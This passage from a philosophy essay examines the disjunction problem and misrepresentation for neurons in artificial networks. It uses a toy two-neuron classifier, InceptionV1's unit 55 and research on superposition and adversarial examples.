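The disjunction problem arises when one symbol has several causes. Mariano argued that causal theories face a second problem when one cause has several symbols. Horses cause the symbol "horse", but suppose they also regularly cause "cow". If a symbol means horse because horses cause it, the theory can't determine which of the two symbols means horse. We may have to conclude that "horse"-or-"cow" means horse. When both problems occur together, "horse"-or-"cow" means horse-or-cow.

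It is tempting to reply that "cow" obviously means cow. But a causal theory starts with bare shapes or sounds, and it is supposed to explain why one of them means cow. Mariano considers three ways out on Fodor's behalf:

- Fodor could simply declare that "horse" is the relevant symbol. The theorist would then be deciding what means what, and the theory was supposed to find this in nature.
- He could add a second dependence condition, on which horses cause "cow" only because they cause "horse". Mariano imagines Mary, who develops a rare brain disease and can no longer produce "horse" but can still produce "cow". Horses would still cause "cow" in her, so the condition fails.
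- He could rule out "cow" because it already has a meaning of its own. But Fodor wanted to explain the content of each symbol separately, without relying on the contents of others.

In the two-neuron network, a car activates both N and M. If we delete the car connection to either neuron, cars still activate the other, so neither response depends on the other and Mary's case applies directly. In InceptionV1, a car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If there are five, any of 31 groups of one or more neurons might represent the car, and if we allow weighted combinations, the number of candidates is unlimited.

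Splitting neurons makes this problem worse. Dividing N and M by their inputs gives each of them a car part. Bağcı and colleagues admit that parts of different neurons may encode the same concept. They suggest removing the duplicates where this matters, though the result would no longer exactly match the original network.

More than one thing can represent a car. Mariano calls it intolerable for "horse" and "cow" each to mean horse, but two thermometers in a room can both measure its temperature. N and M could both represent the car in this way if each were a full signal for a car, but only the two together distinguish a car from a cat or a dog.

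### Do causal tests pick out the right unit?

The natural reply to Mariano is to interfere with the network. The vehicle for "car" should be whatever we have to remove to make the network stop representing the car while still representing everything else. The table lists three ways of trying this on a picture of a cat with a car.

| Change | N, M | cat readout | dog readout | car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
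| none | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| set N to zero | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| set M to zero | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| subtract the car's arrow, (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting N to zero removes both the car and the cat, and a dog appears. Setting M to zero leaves some of the car behind. Subtracting the car's arrow removes the car and leaves the cat untouched, so the direction does better on this test than either neuron. Bağcı and colleagues did something similar with a model that writes captions for pictures. They asked it whether there was, for example, a cake in the picture, then suppressed the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". At several levels of removal, the new captions kept more of the other things in the picture than they did when the researchers changed whole neurons or the features of sparse autoencoders.

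The test is less decisive for the cat, because two different changes remove the cat and keep the car. We can subtract the cat's arrow, (1, 0), which leaves (1, 1) and readouts of 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 1 for car. Or we can set N and M to their average, which leaves (1.5, 1.5) and readouts of 0, 0 and 2. The first change removes what a cat adds to the layer, and the second removes the difference between N and M, which the cat readout uses. These are different directions, and either could be the vehicle for "cat".

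Redundancy can also make tests of single neurons misleading. Suppose two neurons respond only to cars, and a later layer needs just one of them. Silencing either one alone makes no difference, so if we silenced one neuron at a time, we would conclude that neither represents cars. Barez and colleagues add that finding a direction that controls a language model's refusals doesn't rule out that other structures represent refusal too.

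A causal test does at least rule out some features as candidates for a given meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* tested features for plural nouns by changing them and checking which verb the language model then chose. Removing certain features from a plural subject made the model switch to singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it switch to plural verbs. But more features appeared on plural nouns than affected the verb. A theory based only on what activates a feature would have to count every feature that appeared on plural nouns as a candidate for meaning "plural".

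However, the test covers only the behaviour the researchers chose. Another feature in the same study affected the verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. A feature that doesn't affect verbs might still affect the model's choice of pronoun. To find the right units in general, we'd need to know everything that later layers do with them. Researchers might try to learn this from the weights, but some weights between features may reflect only the overlap of the features' directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a whole model works.

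Fodor can't give this reply, because it uses the rest of the system to decide which unit carries a content. Someone who already thinks that a state's content depends on its consumers can easily accept it. But the consumers then have to determine both which unit is the vehicle and what it means. The cat readout responds to the difference between N and M, so on this view the best candidate for the vehicle of "cat" is that difference, which no single neuron carries.

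## Can such a neuron misrepresent?

A smoke alarm whose sound means "there is a fire" is wrong when burnt toast sets it off. If the sound meant only "something has set off this alarm", it could never be wrong. Likewise, N's firing can be a mistake only if something other than the cause of that firing, such as the network's wiring or training, determines what it represents.

To misrepresent, the firing must also be a state that can be inaccurate. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) limits misrepresentation to "attributive" states, which present an object as having a property. Beliefs and perceptual experiences are attributive. A desire for coffee is not, so it isn't inaccurate when there is no coffee. N's firing may not attribute anything either. The main reason to think it does is that the readouts use N as a sign of what is in the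 picture, and people treat the readouts as statements about the picture.

The table shows whether N's firing misrepresents each of four pictures. The last column treats N and M together as the vehicle and assigns each pair of activations the content that fits pictures of a single thing, so (1, 0) means "cat" and (1, 1) means "car".

| Picture | N, M | N means "cat or car" | N has two contents | N has no content | N and M are one vehicle |
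|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | true | true as "cat", false as "car" | neither | "cat": true |
| car | 1, 1 | true | false as "cat", true as "car" | neither | "car": true |
| red panda | 0.6, 0 | false | false either way | neither | "cat": false |
| cat and dog | 1, 1 | true | true as "cat", false as "car" | neither | "car": false |

If N has no content, its firing can't be wrong, but the network's output can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes derived meaning, which comes from people's conventions, from underived meaning. A red octagon means "stop" because people agreed that it does, and the label "cat" means cat in the same way. So when a red panda produces a cat readout of 0.6, that output is a mistake whether or not N has content.

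The verdict on the red panda depends on treating any firing as an unqualified claim. We could instead read the activation as a degree of confidence, so that 0.6 means "probably a cat or a car". A forecast of a 60% chance of rain isn't false just because the day stays dry. Likewise, no single firing at 0.6 would be false, and we could fault N only if a cat or a car was present much less than 60% of the time when N fired at that level.

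### Choosing a content for each firing

If N has two contents, then for three of the four pictures we can't say whether its firing is true until something determines which one the firing has. For the red panda, the firing is false on either content, just as "he's at the bank" is false on both readings if he is at home.

Suppose the cause of the firing determines its content, but the only possible contents are "cat" and "car". The firing then means "cat" when a cat causes it and "car" when a car does, so N can never misrepresent a car as a cat. Firing for a red panda is still an error, because a red panda is neither. The firing is therefore true for a cat or a car, even if there is also a dog in the picture, and false for a red panda, exactly as if N meant "cat or car".

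Suppose instead that M selects N's content, so that N means "cat" when M is silent and "car" when M fires. The verdicts are then true, true, false and false, the same as in the column that treats N and M as one vehicle. So whichever way the content is selected, the ambiguity answer gives the same verdicts as one of its rivals for every picture in the table.

A different kind of selector might separate them. *QPM* (2025), which presents an interpretable image classifier, proposes that a feature can have many meanings over a whole dataset but only one among the photographs close to a particular class. Its example is a feature for the red eye of the bronzed cowbird. According to the paper, a feature with several meanings does little harm in training unless it fires on a photograph that already strongly activates a class it supports. Training should therefore keep the feature's meanings apart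 around each class.

By analogy, N might mean "cat" among photographs of animals and "car" among photographs of streets. In a photograph of a dog with a car parked behind it, N fires at 1 and M at 2, and the dog and car readouts are both positive, as they should be. But if this counts as an animal photograph, N's firing means "cat" and is false, although it would be true on the other accounts. To use this selector, we would need to say what makes a photograph an animal photograph. If the activations of other neurons determine this, we are again treating a pattern of neurons as the vehicle. If a person sorts the photographs, N's content depends on that person. The paper offers its proposal as a hypothesis about its own classifier, and nobody has tested it on unit 55.

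### A cat and a dog in one picture

When a picture shows a cat and a dog but no car, c and d are 1 and k is 0. Both neurons fire at 1, and the readouts are:

cat = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0
dog = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0
car = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1

The network misses both animals and indicates a car that isn't there. If N means "cat or car" and M means "dog or car", both neurons are correct, and the mistake first appears in the car readout. If the pair (1, 1) means "car", the pair is already incorrect, and the readout passes on its content correctly.

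One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what we'd have to change to prevent the mistake. Changing the readouts isn't enough, because a car alone produces the same activations as a cat with a dog. Suppose that 99 of every 100 pictures that produce (1, 1) show a car alone and the other shows a cat with a dog. The car readout that minimises the average squared error would output 0.99 for (1, 1), so it would strongly indicate a car even when the picture shows a cat with a dog.

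We could prevent this mistake by having both neurons put a weight of 2 on cars, so that N = ReLU(c + 2k) and M = ReLU(d + 2k). A car then produces (2, 2), while a cat with a dog still produces (1, 1). If we also change the car readout to ReLU(N + M − 2)/2, a car gives 1 and a cat with a dog gives 0. The network still misses the two animals, but it no longer indicates a car. "Cat or car" describes when N fires equally well before and after the change, but (1, 1) is no longer the pattern for a car. This is some evidence that the mistake was in the pair.

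It isn't decisive, because a false conclusion can be drawn from true evidence. A doctor may give the most likely diagnosis for a patient's symptoms and be wrong because the patient has a rare disease with the same symptoms. Nobody would say the symptoms were false. A defender of disjunctive contents can compare N and M to the symptoms and the readout to the diagnosis.

We can also test the network by strengthening a signal instead of removing it, which Barez and colleagues expect to affect behaviour too. Adding 1 to N in an empty picture raises the cat readout to 1. Adding 1 to N in a picture of a dog raises the car readout to 1 and lowers the dog readout to 0, so the effect of raising N depends on M. Adding 1 to both neurons raises the car readout and leaves the other two unchanged, whether the picture is empty or shows a cat or a dog. This favours the pair as the vehicle for "car".

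The test is less favourable for "cat". The cat and dog readouts can't both be positive, because one needs N to be greater than M and the other needs M to be greater than N. The network therefore couldn't give both labels, whatever the two activations were, and was bound to get this picture wrong.

We can't locate the mistake by looking at what training corrects, either. If the network were trained on this picture with the correct labels, the error in the car readout would push N and M by −1 each and raise the readout's own threshold. The other two readouts are exactly at zero, where training programs by convention pass back no correction. Training would therefore weaken N's response to a cat that was there. If N's mistakes were the responses that training corrects, N would be wrong here even though it means "cat or car" and there is a cat.

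### Errors in real networks

InceptionV1, the network that contains unit 55, can make errors of roughly this kind. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the activation patterns that a million photographs produced in its layers and estimated which labels each pattern favoured. When they compared the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

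They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one for about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come only from covering up evidence for the original label. They chose the examples by hand and tested only one network.

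The baseball is more like the fox in the cat-and-car case than like the car. Carter and colleagues describe such detectors as responding to different concepts that look alike, so a single content such as "red marks next to something white" might cover both causes. Unlike unit 55, their detector is also a pattern across many neurons. Their result shows that a shared signal can lead to a wrong label in this network, but not that unit 55 causes errors in this way.

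More recent work has studied interference between features whose directions overlap, even if the things they represent don't look alike. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of a feature as the sum of its own activation and the interference from every other active feature. In the two-neuron network, the car's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). A cat and a dog each contribute 0.71 along it, for a total of 1.41. A car by itself also gives 1.41, so when the picture shows a cat and a dog but no car, the whole car signal is interference.

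Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer although the right answer hasn't changed. They started with a small artificial task in which each input contained evidence for several classes and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate the correct answer after every change, so they could always tell whether a new answer was an error or a correct response to the changed input.

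When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, the changes that caused errors closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.00 for random changes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no errors, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

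They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the labels. An image altered to make one of these classifiers mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. For a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The correlations show that interference shapes these errors, but errors have other causes too. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim it is necessary.

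Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip at the point where features pair up in opposite directions. Training the networks on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones reduced both the vulnerability and the amount of superposition.

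Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier. In the last layer they examined, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average, images altered by a weaker method about 128, and images altered by a strong method about 351. We'd expect more active features if the alterations work through interference, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they couldn't show that superposition causes errors there.

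The errors in these experiments are in outputs whose correct values people already know, so the experiments don't show whether a neuron earlier in the network represented something falsely. They do favour explaining such errors with directions, because the overlaps predict which wrong signals appear and roughly how strong they are. The contents "cat or car" and "dog or car" don't predict how strong a wrong signal will be.

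### Can we always widen the content?

N's mistake about the red panda disappears if N means "cat, car or red panda", and we could remove any other mistake by adding to the list in the same way. A theory that allows error has to rule out such additions.

| Theory | What limits the content | Is the red panda in it? |
|---|---|---|
| simplest causal theory | nothing | yes |
| Fodor | links that depend on no other link | no by the deletion test, yes if we change how cats look |
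| Dretske | whatever triggered N during training | only if a red panda triggered N during training |
| Millikan, Neander and Shea | responses that training kept because they improved the labels | no, unless people labelled red pandas "cat" |
| Rupert | a single natural kind | no, and cars aren't either |
| Usher | the kind with the highest firing rate | no, because adding a kind can't raise the rate above the best one |
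| highest mutual information | the set with the strongest statistical connection | yes, in the example with 1,000 photographs |

Most of the theories exclude red pandas from what the neuron represents, but Rupert's and Usher's do so by excluding "cat or car" as well. Only the theories based on training easily include cars while excluding red pandas, and they do so only if training went a certain way.

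We may not always want to exclude red pandas from what N represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in good viewing conditions may have no representation of dogs, only one of the dog family. N always responds to red pandas in clear photographs, so by that reasoning it may never have meant "cat".

We can also widen the content by describing how things look instead of adding another animal. N receives 0.4 from slit-pupilled eyes and 0.6 from a furry face, so a gecko with slit pupils would take it to 0.4. If N means "slit pupils, a furry face or a car", the red panda and the gecko both fit, and N would be wrong only if one of its inputs were wrong, for example if the earlier neuron for furry faces fired for a rug. Training gives some reason to doubt this reading, because it strengthened N's response to eyes and faces that occurred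 together in cats, and a response to either alone would have led to the wrong label.

### Mistakes that happen every time

Mendelovici thinks these theories allow error in the wrong places. Each picks out the circumstances that fix a state's content, such as the learning period or the conditions in which the state helped an animal's ancestors. Whatever regularly triggers the state in those circumstances becomes its content, so the state can't be wrong there. This stops the list of things the state represents from growing, but it also means that a mistake can happen only when something else has gone wrong, such as bad light or a change in surroundings.

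Mendelovici argues that a state could be wrong without any such fault. If nothing in the world is really coloured, then people are wrong whenever they see a tomato as red, and wrong in the same way each time. She calls this reliable misrepresentation and compares it with an exam that gives a student the same score every time but doesn't measure what it should. Such mistakes could be useful. Someone who always sees their car as red can find it in a car park by looking for red, even if the car has no colour.

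A theory based on natural selection has trouble with this example. Our ancestors benefited from responding to the way surfaces reflect light, so the state would come to mean that property, and the experience would be correct. Fodor's theory has trouble too. If there are no colours, colours don't trigger the state in the actual world, but reflecting surfaces still do, so their link to the state doesn't seem to depend on a link between colours and the state.

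Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that theories based on selection can allow for most cases of reliable misrepresentation. For example, cockroaches have hairs that detect moving air, and a strong enough gust makes them run. The state that triggers running means that a predator is near, though most of these alarms are probably false. Similarly, a toad raised in a laboratory snaps at food pellets all its life, and its state is wrong every time if that state means "fly". Artiga concedes that his theory can't allow one property to explain why a state is useful and stable over generations while the state represents a different property. But he says that this only restates the theory, so it can't be an objection to it.

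Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts part of this and tightens her definition, so that every use of the state to attribute the property must be false. The cockroach no longer qualifies, since it is sometimes right. But she argues that a restatement can still be an objection. A theory on which people imagine only what is true would imply that anyone could predict the future by imagining it, and that would be a good reason to reject the theory however directly the implication followed. She also thinks we sometimes need reliable errors to explain how people reason. For example, people may expect an object that is heavy on Earth to be just as hard to lift on the Moon because their experience presents weight as belonging to the object itself.

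Her first argument seems right, since a consequence can be unacceptable even if it is obvious. The second lets us test whether N's response to cars could be a regular mistake. Someone might say that N means only "cat" and is usefully wrong about every car. This error doesn't meet Mendelovici's later definition, because N is right about cats, but it is similarly useful and regular. If N's response to cars were like the experience of weight, it should lead to further mistakes, with the network treating cars as cats in some respect. It doesn't, because the cat readout is 0 for a car. Researchers could check whether unit 55's response to car photographs raises the scores for cat labels, but the published descriptions of the unit don't include this test.

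Regular error is easier to produce with red pandas. Suppose someone trains the two-neuron network, then connects it to a camera in a red panda enclosure. N fires at 0.6 for every animal, and if training fixed its content as "cat or car", every firing is false. This is like Artiga's toad. Mendelovici objects that such cases don't last in nature, because selection soon favours the response to the new cause and the content changes to match. But the network's weights stay fixed after training, so N could keep misrepresenting red pandas indefinitely. This still wouldn't be what she calls a clean case, because the error depends on a change of surroundings.
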